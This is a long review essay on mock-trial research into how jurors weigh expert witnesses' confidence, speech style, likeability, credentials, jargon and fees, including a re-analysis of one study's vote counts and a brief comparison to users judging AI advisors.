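# Expert Witness Demeanor: What Jury Research Found and What It Suggests for AI Advisors

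## How jurors meet expert evidence and how researchers study it

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions on a subject most people know little about, such as the cause of a cancer or the reliability of human memory. Other witnesses mostly report what they saw or heard. In the United States, each side usually finds and pays its own experts, and when a case goes to a jury, people with no training in the subject have to choose between them. Legal psychologists have studied that choice for decades. Much of their work concerns demeanor, which is how a witness looks, sounds and phrases things, rather than the content of the testimony.

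In 1901 Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, asked how jurors could choose between two experts when the experience behind each opinion is "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Jurors need experts because they lack the knowledge themselves, so they also cannot check what the experts tell them. Hand thought it an anomaly that experts testified before juries as witnesses. Older courts had picked jurors who already knew the trade in question or had taken advice directly from skilled people. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, extends the same problem to judges, few of whom studied science. Jurors can fall back on whether a witness seems credible, which Saks (2023) calls "more of an illusion than a solution".

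A person who asks an AI advisor about a drug interaction or a lease is in a similar position to a juror. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) compares the gap in knowledge between some AI systems and their users to the one between experts and laypeople. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that current models can sound authoritative even when they are wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) raises the problem that users cannot verify advice without timely feedback. The user also doesn't normally see anyone cross-examine the AI system.

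### From the judge to the jury room

If one side objects to the other side's expert, the judge has to decide whether the evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. Lawyers call this gatekeeping. For much of the twentieth century American courts followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision on polygraph evidence, and asked whether a method had won general acceptance in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court dropped that as the sole test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a suit by families who blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, puts the change this way: under *Frye* a judge could more or less count heads among scientists, while under *Daubert* the judge must understand the science well enough to assess it. The Court suggested five things to look at:

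- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use
- how widely the scientific community accepts it

No single factor is decisive. Chief Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, complained that the ruling turned trial judges into "amateur scientists". Two later decisions clarified the test. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court let judges reject an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it applied the reliability requirement to every kind of expert, including the tire-failure analyst in that case.

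Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the test for admitting expert testimony. Under the text in force since December 2023 (*Rule 702*, 2023), the party offering the expert must show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on enough facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A Rule 707, proposed in 2025, would apply the same test to some machine-generated evidence. The judge does not have to find that the expert is right, so two experts who disagree can both pass, and the official notes to the rule describe exclusion as the exception. Jurors therefore hear testimony of uneven quality.

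At this stage, courts and rulemakers are wary of cues. When the *Daubert* case returned to the appeals court, the judges wrote that an expert's qualifications, conclusions and assurances of reliability were not enough. The notes in the U.S. Code advise forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty when a method is subjective, because jurors may be unable to tell when a conclusion goes further than the method can support. Some appeals courts also warn trial judges not to call a witness an "expert" in front of the jury, because the word may sound like the judge's endorsement.

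Once the judge allows an expert to testify, the lawyer who called the expert conducts the direct examination, which usually covers the expert's background, methods and opinion. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the expert and may call another expert to dispute the testimony. The judge instructs the jurors on the burden of proof and on how to weigh witnesses' testimony, and the jurors then deliberate, usually until they all agree. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence".

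That legal rule rests on the psychological assumption that these procedures let a lay audience find the flaws. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera, writing in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, recalls how the decision changed the research. Earlier experiments had asked whether expert testimony influenced verdicts, and had repeatedly found that it did. After 1993 the more useful question was whether it *should* have, given the quality of the evidence behind it.

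### Content and cues

By the late 1970s psychologists had published many studies of persuasion, with conflicting results. The same feature of a speaker helped in one experiment, had no effect in another and backfired in a third. Valez, Neal and Kovera (2016), in *Juries, Witnesses, and Persuasion*, describe how two models from the early 1980s explained the conflict. In both, people can judge a message by either of two routes. With central processing, a listener weighs the evidence and reasoning in the message. This takes effort, so the listener must be able to follow the argument and care enough to try. With peripheral processing, the listener decides whether a claim is right by using features of the speaker or the delivery, such as a title, a fee or a steady voice, as shortcuts. These features are called cues. The models differ only in that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's has a person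 use one route or the other, while Shelly Chaiken's allows both at once.

If people rely on cues because they cannot follow the content, experiments should find that the same cue sways jurors more when the testimony is dense than when it is plain. The cue should also sway people who dislike hard thinking more than people who enjoy it. Psychologists measure this trait with a questionnaire on "need for cognition". Hans observes that trials encourage careful thought through long presentations by both sides, instructions and deliberation, but that jurors may fall back on superficial signs of credibility when testimony confuses them.

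Jurors can sometimes reasonably rely on cues. Judges instruct them to consider an expert's credentials, as Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) point out in *Individual versus group decision making*, and a toxicologist probably knows more about toxins than a dentist. Relying on a cue becomes a problem when it doesn't match the quality of the evidence, for instance when a distinguished professor relies on a badly designed study. A juror who goes by the professor's title then reaches the wrong answer with some confidence.

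The confidence heuristic is the shortcut of treating the more confident speaker as the more accurate one. Valez and colleagues list confidence among four qualities that make a witness credible to jurors, along with likability, knowledge and trustworthiness. The shortcut is sensible if people are surer of the things they know well, but its reliability depends on calibration, the match between how sure an advisor is and how often the advisor is right. Jurors typically see an expert in one trial and never learn the true answer, so they have no track record from which to judge the expert's calibration.

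Jurors also bring their own beliefs, which are separate from the cues and content of the testimony. According to the research that Hans reviews, jurors build a running story of what happened rather than adding up evidence item by item, and they take in evidence more readily when it fits the story. In an older experiment that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies of whether it deters crime, and each group found the study on its own side more convincing. Hans and several collaborators ran a mock trial with DNA evidence in which people with more worries about science understood that evidence less accurately. So a juror who rejects a nervous expert may be reacting to the nervousness, but may also have distrusted the science before the expert testified.

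### The mock trial

Real trials offer few ways to separate these explanations. Court records show verdicts, but cases with persuasive experts also differ from other cases in many other ways. Researchers can interview jurors afterwards, but people are often unaware of what swayed them. Ross (2024) notes in *Mock juries, real trials* that researchers have almost no access to live criminal deliberations.

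Most of the evidence on demeanor therefore comes from mock trials. The researcher writes a case with expert testimony, then makes versions that keep the same words but differ in a single feature, such as the expert's tone of voice. The researcher randomly assigns each participant, or mock juror, to one version. The mock jurors read, hear or watch the trial, give a verdict and usually rate the expert on credibility and similar qualities. Random assignment spreads prior attitudes roughly evenly across the groups, so if the groups' verdicts or ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to the feature that varied.

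Mock trials also let researchers score verdicts for accuracy, which is almost never possible in real trials. Salerno and colleagues had 192 students listen to an audio recording about a worker who blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals known as PCBs. Two experts disagreed about whether PCBs cause cancer, and each relied on a study in rats. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, while the other had none of these. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the stronger study.

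They also tried to keep cues from affecting the comparison. The experts had similar credentials and fees, the strong study supported the worker in half the recordings and the company in the other half, and the two actors swapped roles. Every participant heard the lawyers attack both experts over credentials, pay and how often they testified for one side, but only half also heard a lawyer go through the flaws in the weak study. The students gave individual verdicts, deliberated in 32 juries of six for up to half an hour, and then answered again.

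This experiment was elaborate for the field. Mock jurors are often students or paid volunteers, and the trial may be a short written summary. Many studies stop before any deliberation, and the verdict has no consequences. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* participants spent an average of about 14 minutes on one experiment and about 8 on another. Real jurors hear a case for days, sometimes months, with the defendant in the room.

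Some of these limits look less serious than others. Bornstein (1999) reviewed two decades of jury simulations and found few signs that the type of participant or the medium used to present the trial changed the results. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites later work that found negligible differences between students and members of the community. It also cites a separate finding that at most 15% of jurors change their minds while deliberating.

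The short materials and the missing stakes are harder to dismiss, and it isn't obvious which way they bias the results. A bored volunteer with nothing at stake should rely on cues more than a real juror would. But real testimony is also longer and more technical, which should push real jurors towards cues as well. *Illuminations and Shadows Jury Simulations* points out that researchers have lacked the theory and data to know when a more realistic simulation is worth its cost. A mock trial is good evidence that a cue can change judgments when everything else is equal, but much weaker evidence of how many real verdicts the cue changes.

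### Sensitivity and skepticism

Suppose mock jurors believe a weak expert too readily, and a remedy such as a warning from the judge lowers their belief in that expert. The warning may simply have made them doubt experts in general, so the drop alone doesn't show that it worked.

*An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* summarizes work by the psychologist Brian Cutler and colleagues on how jurors may respond when an expert explains how eyewitness memory fails. The testimony may have no effect. It may produce skepticism, so that jurors believe all eyewitnesses less, however good a view the witness had. Or it may produce sensitivity, so that jurors learn to tell good conditions for an identification from bad ones. The same distinction applies to remedies for weak expert evidence. A remedy that produces sensitivity lowers belief in weak evidence more than in strong evidence,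 while one that produces skepticism lowers belief in both equally.

The invented figures below illustrate the difference. They represent average belief in an expert on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Invented figures | Weak expert | Strong expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Remedy that produces sensitivity | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Remedy that produces skepticism | 50 | 60 | 10 |

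Both remedies lower belief in the weak expert by 20 points, so an experiment with only a weak expert could not distinguish them. To tell them apart, a researcher subtracts the fall in belief in the strong expert from the fall in belief in the weak one, which gives 20 − 0 = 20 for the first remedy and 20 − 20 = 0 for the second. Suppose jurors side with a party only if their belief in its expert is above 65. With no remedy, both experts win. Under the first remedy, only the strong expert wins. Under the second, both lose, even though the strong expert's science is sound.

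So a proper test needs at least four groups, with weak and strong evidence each shown with and without the remedy. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) used this design in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*. They showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial with either a weak or a strong eyewitness identification, and with either New Jersey's new jury instruction or a standard one.

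*An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* also reports a review by the psychologists Michael Leippe and Donna Eisenstadt, in which expert testimony about eyewitnesses made jurors more skeptical in 10 of the 12 studies done before 1995. Only two of the eight studies that could test for sensitivity found it.

Jurors can be sensitive to the quality of expert evidence, though. In the PCB trial, Salerno and colleagues had students rate each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after deliberation. Among students who had heard about the flaws in the weak study, the weak expert's average fell from 4.45 to 3.52, while the strong expert's rose from 4.52 to 5.07. Among those who had heard only about credentials, pay and past testimony, the weak expert's average fell from 4.88 to 4.36, while the strong expert's rose from 4.64 to 4.76. Ratings shifted in the strong expert's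 favor in both groups, but the shift was more than twice as large when the cross-examination had addressed the study's flaws.

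## Mock-trial experiments on confidence and manner

If jurors use the confidence heuristic, an expert who sounds surer should persuade them more. Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, tested this with a murder case at the sentencing stage. A prosecution expert testified that the convicted defendant was likely to commit more violence. Two male actors each played the expert at low, medium and high confidence, and 317 psychology students each watched one of the films. American courts keep people who reject the death penalty outright off juries in capital cases, so the researchers dropped the 18 students who rejected it, leaving 299.

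The three versions differed in these ways:

| | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | quivering | moderate, stable | loud, strong |
| Pace | uneven | moderate | rapid |
| Fluency | stumbles, corrections, broken sentences | clear, smooth narrative | highly fluent |
| Posture | awkward | upright, at ease | upright, leaning forward |
| Wording | "you know", to seek reassurance | "I am reasonably certain" | "I am certain", "always", "all" |
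| Other signs | fixed stare, visible nerves, requests to repeat questions | consistent eye contact, apt answers | assertive mannerisms |

After the film, the students filled in the Witness Credibility Scale, which most of the later experiments on expert manner also use. It consists of 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as unkind and kind or shaken and poised, and the mock juror rates the witness between each pair from 1 to 10. The scale has five pairs each for confidence, likeability, trustworthiness and knowledge, so each part is scored from 5 to 50 and the total from 20 to 200. The psychologists who built it gave 264 students 41 items and kept 20 that fell into these four groups. For knowledge, jurors rate how logical, informed, wise, educated and scientific the expert seems. The scale measures only how the expert comes across, so an expert whose testimony is wrong could still score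 200.

The students rated the low-confidence expert far less credible than the medium- and high-confidence experts (p < .001 for both comparisons). They also rated the medium-confidence expert more credible than the high-confidence one (p = .013). Trial consultants could conclude that an expert should sound moderately confident.

### How far the confidence result goes

The statistical evidence for a difference between medium and high confidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. The researchers compared three pairs of groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. Multiplying the p-value by three, a strict correction, gives .039, still below the usual .05 cutoff.

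A bigger problem is that the students did not rate the "high" expert as significantly more confident than the "medium" one (p = .297). Viewers in a pilot study had told all three levels apart, but they answered a single question about confidence, while the main experiment used five adjective pairs. The high expert scored lower than the medium one on likeability (p < .001) and trustworthiness (p = .003), but the researchers report no significant drop on knowledge. It's therefore hard to read the result as a penalty for excess confidence, and it looks more like a penalty for pushy delivery. Cramer and his coauthors similarly suggest that viewers may have found the fast speech too intense, the refusal to admit doubt cocky, and the forward lean too eager.

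Voice, pace, posture and wording all changed together, so nobody can say which of them lowered the expert's ratings. The wording matters most in judging the students' reactions. An expert who is "certain" that someone will be violent in the future claims more than a psychological evaluation can support, so a mock juror who marks the expert down for that is responding sensibly, and partly to content, rather than just to a cue such as leaning forward.

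The researchers thought their findings partly contradicted the confidence heuristic, which predicts that credibility keeps rising with confidence. The rise in credibility from low to medium confidence fits the heuristic well, but the drop from medium to high is weak evidence against it, because the medium- and high-confidence experts seemed about equally confident.

The students also rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to recommend a death sentence based on the testimony. After the researchers accounted for support for the death penalty and some background traits, the students' ratings of the expert on the four parts of the scale explained another 47% of the variation in these answers. Trustworthiness and knowledge each predicted the recommendation, but confidence (p = .68) and likeability did not.

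Confidence may still influence sentences, because the analysis tests only whether rated confidence adds anything once trustworthiness and knowledge are accounted for. If a steady voice persuades people by making an expert seem knowledgeable, its effect shows up under knowledge. *A Confidence-Credibility Model of Expert Witness Persuasion* (Cramer, DeCoster and colleagues, 2011) later reported support for a similar chain, in which confidence affects persuasion through credibility. The 2009 paper does not compare death recommendations across the three films, which would have been the direct test. Its sentencing result is a correlation between answers that the same students gave minutes apart, and some of the influence may run from sentencing preference to trust, since students who already favored execution had a reason to find the prosecution's expert trustworthy.

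### Powerful and powerless speech

An older line of research changed only the way a witness spoke. In the summer of 1974, researchers recorded all the criminal trials in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, more than 150 hours of tape. Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978), in *The Power of Language*, describe a style they often heard on the tapes and named "powerless". Its speakers hedge with "I think" or "kinda", fill pauses with "uh", add "sir" and "please", end statements with the rising pitch of a question, and overuse words such as "very" and "definitely". Asked how long she had waited for an ambulance, a powerless speaker says "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes", while a powerful speaker says "Twenty minutes".

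Poor and less educated witnesses used the powerless style most, and women used it more than men. Well-educated professional men and expert witnesses of both sexes mostly spoke in the powerful style. A witness's style seemed to reflect social standing, which is a poor guide to whether the witness saw the accident clearly.

Actors re-recorded real testimony by a woman who had been with a patient in an ambulance when it hit a car. The four tapes had the same facts but varied the witness's sex and style of speech, which was either powerful or powerless. The female witness's powerful tape had 2 hedges and no intensifiers, while her powerless tape had 22 hedges and 35 intensifiers. Ninety-six students each heard one tape and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

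The powerless style lowered every rating. The woman's competence rating fell from 2.61 to 0.85, and the man's from 2.44 to 0.18. Belief that the witness was telling the truth fell from 3.70 to 1.88 for the woman and from 4.24 to 2.86 for the man. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant, and the tenth narrowly missed the usual threshold. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they again found large differences, even among students they had warned about speech styles. Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr also published work on the two styles in 1978, and O'Barr discussed them again in his 1982 book *Linguistic Evidence*.

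These are large effects for a change that doesn't alter the facts, but they come from testimony by a lay witness describing an event. Hedges can be informative in that setting, since a person who says "it seems like" may be less sure. The article also reports only ratings of the witness. The researchers turned the original manslaughter case into a civil suit partly so they could ask about damages, but the article doesn't report any awards.

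Two later studies bear a little more directly on experts and verdicts. In a simulated trial, *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) found that witnesses with few hedges and hesitations seemed most authoritative, and that both features also affected listeners' judgments of the defendant's guilt. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* found that the effect of hedges on how authoritative speakers seemed, and of hesitations on attitudes to the message, depended on the speaker's expertise. The Durham effects may therefore differ in size for a toxicologist or a forensic psychologist.

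Speaking more formally does not always help a witness. In one Durham trial, an ambulance attendant with little training said "seventy-two hours" for three days and "comatose" for a woman who had only been knocked out. Conley and his colleagues called this strained style "hypercorrect" speech. Students who heard it rated the witness's competence at −0.09, compared with 2.19 for the same testimony in ordinary formal language. Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster deliberately used features of this style in their high-confidence version, so some of the penalty they found may come from stilted wording. Experiments on experts' jargon test that possibility more directly.

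The Durham group also compared long narrative answers with short answers that a lawyer had to draw out question by question. Where the two styles produced clear differences, students rated witnesses who gave long answers more favorably. They seemed to take short answers as a sign that the lawyer had little faith in the witness, and rated the witness lower as a result.

### Likeability, warmth and displays of knowledge

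*Credibility in the courtroom* (Brodsky, Neal and colleagues, 2009) tested likeability with two films of the same experienced psychologist. He smiled, sat openly and spoke with deference to others in one film but not in the other. Mock jurors found the likeable version more credible and trustworthy, but the sentences they chose did not differ reliably between the two.

In *Warmth and Competence on the Witness Stand*, Neal, Guadagno and colleagues (2012) varied an expert's likeability and knowledge together, using 265 students and both a male and a female expert. The knowledgeable expert had trained at Yale, carried out more than 100 risk assessments and interviewed the defendant several times. The less knowledgeable one was a psychotherapist with two years' practice who had no experience of such assessments and based the opinion on one short interview.

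On a credibility scale from 1 to 10, students gave the likeable and knowledgeable expert an average of 8.14 and the expert with neither quality 6.22. The expert who was only likeable averaged 7.71, and the one who was only knowledgeable averaged 6.81. But neither quality changed the sentence or how strongly the students agreed that the defendant would be violent again.

Neal and her colleagues calculated that likeability ratings alone explained about 51% of the variation in credibility, and knowledge added another 9%. These figures exaggerate how much more likeability matters than knowledge. The total credibility score includes five likeability items, so likeability partly predicts itself. The likeability scripts also differed much more, moving likeability ratings from about 23 to 72, while the knowledge scripts moved knowledge ratings only from about 75 to 87. Most students seem to have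 assumed that anyone testifying as an expert knew the subject.

The expert's gender mattered only in some conditions. When the expert was both unlikeable and inexperienced, students gave the man 6.49 for credibility and the woman 5.87, and they also agreed more with the man. When the expert was likeable and knowledgeable, the man and the woman fared about the same. There was only one actor of each sex, so it's difficult to separate the effect of gender from other differences between the two.

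Parrott and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, varied only how much knowledge the expert displayed. They showed 136 students five-minute films in which real forensic psychologists played the witness. The students noticed the difference, but it did not make the expert seem more trustworthy or confident, and it did not affect how much they agreed with the expert or what sentence they chose. They rated the more knowledgeable expert less likeable, at 35.62 out of 50 compared with 39.58.

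That last result is shaky because its p-value was .020, and the researchers had set a stricter threshold of .01 for these comparisons. The students may also have disliked the knowledgeable expert's boast that "as far as I know I've never been wrong". In the earlier experiment by Neal and her colleagues, displays of knowledge that included the same line had no effect on likeability.

### When the quality of the evidence also varies

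The likeability scripts were also flawed because the likeable expert made modest statements that left room for error, while the unlikeable one overstated his certainty. Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, point out that admitting limits is part of good expert evidence, so the earlier studies may have measured the quality of the evidence as well as the expert's likeability. They also suspected that mock jurors relied on likeability because a short script gave them little else to judge by.

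The researchers added three pages of questioning to the existing testimony. In the strong version, the expert had interviewed the defendant for 15 hours and used a validated assessment method, his tested accuracy was 90–94%, and independent specialists had checked his opinion. In the weak version, he relied on a half-hour interview and a modified method, his accuracy had never been tested, and he cited the agreement of a law enforcement official on the same case. The strong expert also had better credentials, so "quality" here includes some cues as well as the content of the testimony.

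In the first experiment, 218 American adults read a transcript. They rated the expert's credibility and the value and weight of the testimony, then chose a sentence of death or life in prison. The researchers averaged the ratings into one persuasiveness score.

| Expert in the first experiment | Persuasiveness (0–100) | Chose death |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, likeable | 84.5 | 34.5% |
| Strong evidence, unlikeable | 72.8 | 43.9% |
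| Weak evidence, likeable | 62.7 | 22.0% |
| Weak evidence, unlikeable | 47.9 | 26.8% |

People distinguished strong evidence from weak. An expert with strong evidence scored 22 points higher than one with weak evidence when both were likeable, and 25 points higher when both were unlikeable. An unlikeable manner lowered the score by 12 points when the evidence was strong and by 15 when it was weak, a difference that was not reliable. An unpleasant manner made people more skeptical of the expert without making them more or less sensitive to the quality of the evidence.

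The second experiment, with 238 people, used films for the likeable and unlikeable experts and added a neutral version presented only as a transcript. The likeable expert did no better than the neutral one, but the unlikeable expert scored about 12 points lower than either. People seem to expect an expert to be reasonably pleasant and to mark down one who isn't, though the lack of any gain from friendliness could partly reflect the switch from film to text. The unlikeable expert with strong evidence scored 69.1, almost the same as the likeable expert with weak evidence at 66.9, so an abrasive manner nearly cancelled out the advantage of stronger evidence.

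Likeability had no significant effect on sentences in either experiment, and evidence quality had no reliable effect either. In the first experiment, 39% of those who read the strong expert chose death, compared with 25% of those who read the weak one. In the second, the figures were 27% and 26%. Parrott and colleagues describe a similar gap between ratings and decisions in their own study as potentially good news. The lack of a likeability effect would be reassuring here if mock jurors were relying on content instead, but jurors who also ignore a half-hour interview aren't doing that.

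One likely explanation is that the sentence was a poor measure of the expert's influence. People already have firm views about execution, and a few minutes of testimony may not change many of them. Younan and Martire also suggest that mock jurors can recognize better evidence without knowing how it should affect a sentence. A study of a less clear-cut question, such as whether a chemical caused an illness, might show effects of manner that don't appear when jurors choose between life and death.

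Five papers report the experiments on experts' confidence, likeability and displays of knowledge, and all the experiments adapted the same basic script. A prosecution expert predicts that a convicted murderer will be violent again, and nobody testifies for the defense. Using the same case makes the experiments easy to compare, but they provide less independent evidence than experiments on several different cases would.

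### Honesty, confidence and being right

So far manner looks like a distraction, but it would help jurors if it revealed something about whether the testimony is true. American courts assume it can. A federal model instruction tells jurors to weigh a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" when deciding whether to believe them.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths. In a typical experiment, participants watched or heard strangers for about a minute each, without special training or a lie detector, and half of the statements were lies. Across the studies, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, partly because they tended to believe people. Police officers and others whose jobs might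 have given them practice did little better.

At those rates, participants would believe 61 of 100 true statements and 53 of 100 lies. A statement they believed would be true about 54% of the time, barely more often than one picked at random, so their judgments would give a juror very little help. Participants also detected lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, so a witness's speech may be more useful than face and posture.

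In real trials, witnesses speak for longer than in these experiments, lawyers cross-examine them, and the stakes are higher than in most of the studies. Over half of the groups studied judged speakers who had no special incentive to be believed. Bond and DePaulo also note that the lie-detection ability they measured, though weak, is not zero. But more time and higher stakes may not help if demeanor reveals little. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) offers two explanations for the poor scores. People may look for the wrong signs, in which case better advice should improve their accuracy, or liars and truth tellers may behave too much alike for advice about demeanor to help much.

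Even a perfect lie detector would not solve the juror's main problem with experts, which is that they can be sincere and wrong. In the deception experiments, speakers know the truth and sometimes hide it. An expert who trusts a bad method believes their own testimony, so there is no lie to detect. A forensic examiner, for example, might calmly and honestly give wrong testimony based on an unreliable technique they have used for twenty years.

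Jurors could still learn from demeanor how sure an expert feels. Whether that helps them depends on how well the expert's confidence matches their accuracy. None of these mock trials varied whether the expert's prediction was correct, so they can't show whether mock jurors who rated the nervous or pushy expert lower judged more accurately.

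## Mock-trial experiments on credentials, jargon and pay

Jurors can understand an expert's degrees, job and fee even when they cannot follow the science, so these cues should matter most when the testimony is most technical.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel tested this prediction, which came from laboratory studies of persuasion, in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996). In a 1981 laboratory study, people heard an argument for comprehensive final-year exams, supposedly written by either a national education commission or a high-school class. Those with little personal stake in the exams judged the argument by its source, while those with a stake judged it by its quality. Cooper and his colleagues assumed that jurors care about reaching the right verdict but may be unable to follow a scientist's reasoning.

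They also thought the laboratory studies exaggerated the differences jurors see in court. Opposing experts rarely differ as much as the commission and the high-school class compared in one earlier study. In another, the "complex" message was the simple one with its sentences in random order, whereas even very technical testimony makes sense to someone.

The researchers recruited 54 adults around Princeton, New Jersey, aged 22 to 75, a third of whom had served on a real jury. Each watched a one-hour video of a trial about PCBs, the same chemicals as in the later experiment by Salerno and colleagues. A worker with cancer was suing his employer, which admitted that he had been exposed to PCBs, so the only question was whether they had caused his cancer. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company. There was no cross-examination, and the mock jurors gave individual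 verdicts without deliberating.

The experiment varied only the worker's expert. In the strong-credentials version, he had degrees from prestigious universities, taught at a similarly prestigious one, edited a biology journal and had published 45 articles on cancer. In the modest-credentials version, he had studied at little-known institutions, worked at a large state university and had published far less. The company's expert always had strong credentials and used technical language.

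The worker's expert gave the same evidence in either plain or technical language. Asked about animal studies, he said in the plain version that PCBs had caused liver disease and liver cancer in rats and mice and had harmed the immune system. In the technical version he spoke of "tumor induction", "hepatomegaly" (an enlarged liver) and "lymphoid atrophy" (wasting of immune tissue) in the spleen and thymus. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed equivalent information, though the plain answer mentions liver disease in humans and the technical one discusses only animals, including monkeys. In a pilot test, viewers rated the technical version much harder to understand (9.33 out of 10, compared with 5.20 for the plain version) but about equally persuasive.

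| Testimony | Expert's credentials | Mock jurors | Verdicts for the worker, as printed | Votes implied | Judged probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 12 | 91% | 11 | 95.9 |
| Technical | Modest | 16 | 64% | 10 | 49.2 |
| Plain | Strong | 14 | 64% | 9 | 52.8 |
| Plain | Modest | 12 | 83% | 10 | 69.6 |

The better-credentialed expert won more verdicts and convinced people that PCBs were to blame when the testimony was technical, but he had no advantage when it was plain. This matches the prediction, and later researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that jurors defer to credentials when they can't follow the testimony.

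### Recounting the votes

The verdicts are much weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Cooper and his colleagues report that the difference between 91% and 64% was significant on Fisher's exact test (p = .001). This test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, and anyone can redo it from each group's vote counts.

The paper gives percentages and group sizes, and reports that 40 of the 54 people voted for the worker. Three of the percentages imply votes of 11 of 12, 9 of 14 and 10 of 12. The fourth, 64% of a group of 16, cannot be right, because no number of votes out of 16 rounds to 64%. Ten votes would be 62.5% and would bring the total to the reported 40.

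So 28 people heard technical testimony, and 7 of them voted for the company: 1 of the 12 who saw the strong credentials and 6 of the 16 who saw the modest ones. Suppose credentials made no difference and the 7 company votes fell at random among the 28 people. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people from n, the chance that at most one of those votes would land in the group of 12 is

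[C(7, 0) × C(21, 12) + C(7, 1) × C(21, 11)] / C(28, 12) = 2,762,942 / 30,421,755 ≈ .09

Adding the equally unlikely splits in the opposite direction gives a two-sided p-value of .18. The researchers may have swapped the sizes of the two groups that had 64%, but comparing 11 of 12 with 9 of 14 gives nearly the same value, .17. Either way, chance could easily produce a difference in verdicts this large. The researchers would have needed more than 30 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

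The predicted interaction was that credentials would matter more with technical testimony than with plain testimony. For verdicts, the paper reports a chi-square of 6.91 (p < .01), but the votes it implies give a chi-square of about 4.4 (p ≈ .04). If one of the 11 people who sided with the technical, well-credentialed expert had voted the other way, the p-value would have been about .10.

The evidence from the judged probabilities is stronger. The interaction is strong (F = 12.99, p < .001), and the gap between 95.9 and 49.2 is large. The paper reports a p-value below .01 for that gap, but the test statistic it prints corresponds to a p-value of about .02. A third measure combined each person's verdict with their confidence in it, on a scale from −9 to +9. With technical testimony, the score was 6.45 when the expert had strong credentials and 1.28 when the expert had modest ones. The interaction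 was also significant on this measure.

A fourth measure, the strength of the expert's arguments, is unusable as printed. According to a footnote, lower scores mean stronger arguments, but according to the text, the technical expert with strong credentials had the stronger arguments because he scored 4.64 rather than 2.75.

All these measures come from the same 54 people, so they don't confirm one another the way separate experiments would. The researchers also assigned people to conditions in 19 small groups, each of which watched the video together. Nobody was allowed to talk, but distraction or restlessness in a room could still have affected several answers at once.

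The theory predicts that credentials make no difference when testimony is plain, but people found the expert with modest credentials more convincing, at 69.6 compared with 52.8. Although this difference was not significant by itself, it accounts for about a quarter of the interaction in the judged probabilities.

The eminent expert's loss of 43 points when he spoke plainly is also strange. Cooper and his colleagues suggest that people expect a distinguished scientist to sound complicated and are put off when he doesn't, though they call this speculation. Their test of understanding did not help explain the results either. The mock jurors averaged 7.27 on ten true-or-false questions, where guessing would average 5, and those who heard the technical version did about as well as the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the jargon confused them, though they may have remembered the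 facts without being able to weigh them.

### When a high fee hurts

Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *Hired Gun Effect*, found that credentials can count against an expert, whereas in the PCB trial they could only help or make no difference. A "hired gun" is an expert who seems to say whatever the paying side wants. In three experiments, mock jurors heard scientific testimony in a civil case, and the researchers varied what the jurors learned about the expert's fee, credentials and number of court appearances.

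The first experiment combined high or low pay with strong or weaker credentials. According to Vierling's *Enhancing Credibility in the Courtroom*, an advice article for expert witnesses, the expert persuaded people in every combination except strong credentials with a very large fee. People found that expert unlikeable, annoying and hard to believe.

In the second experiment, the expert always had strong credentials, and the researchers varied the fee and how often the expert testified. People rejected the expert who was both highly paid and a frequent witness. The two results would be consistent if people in the first experiment assumed a distinguished, expensive expert must testify for a living.

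The third experiment comes closest to retesting the 1996 prediction. The researchers presented the testimony in an easy version and a difficult one. People judged the expert more harshly for high pay and frequent testifying only when the testimony was difficult.

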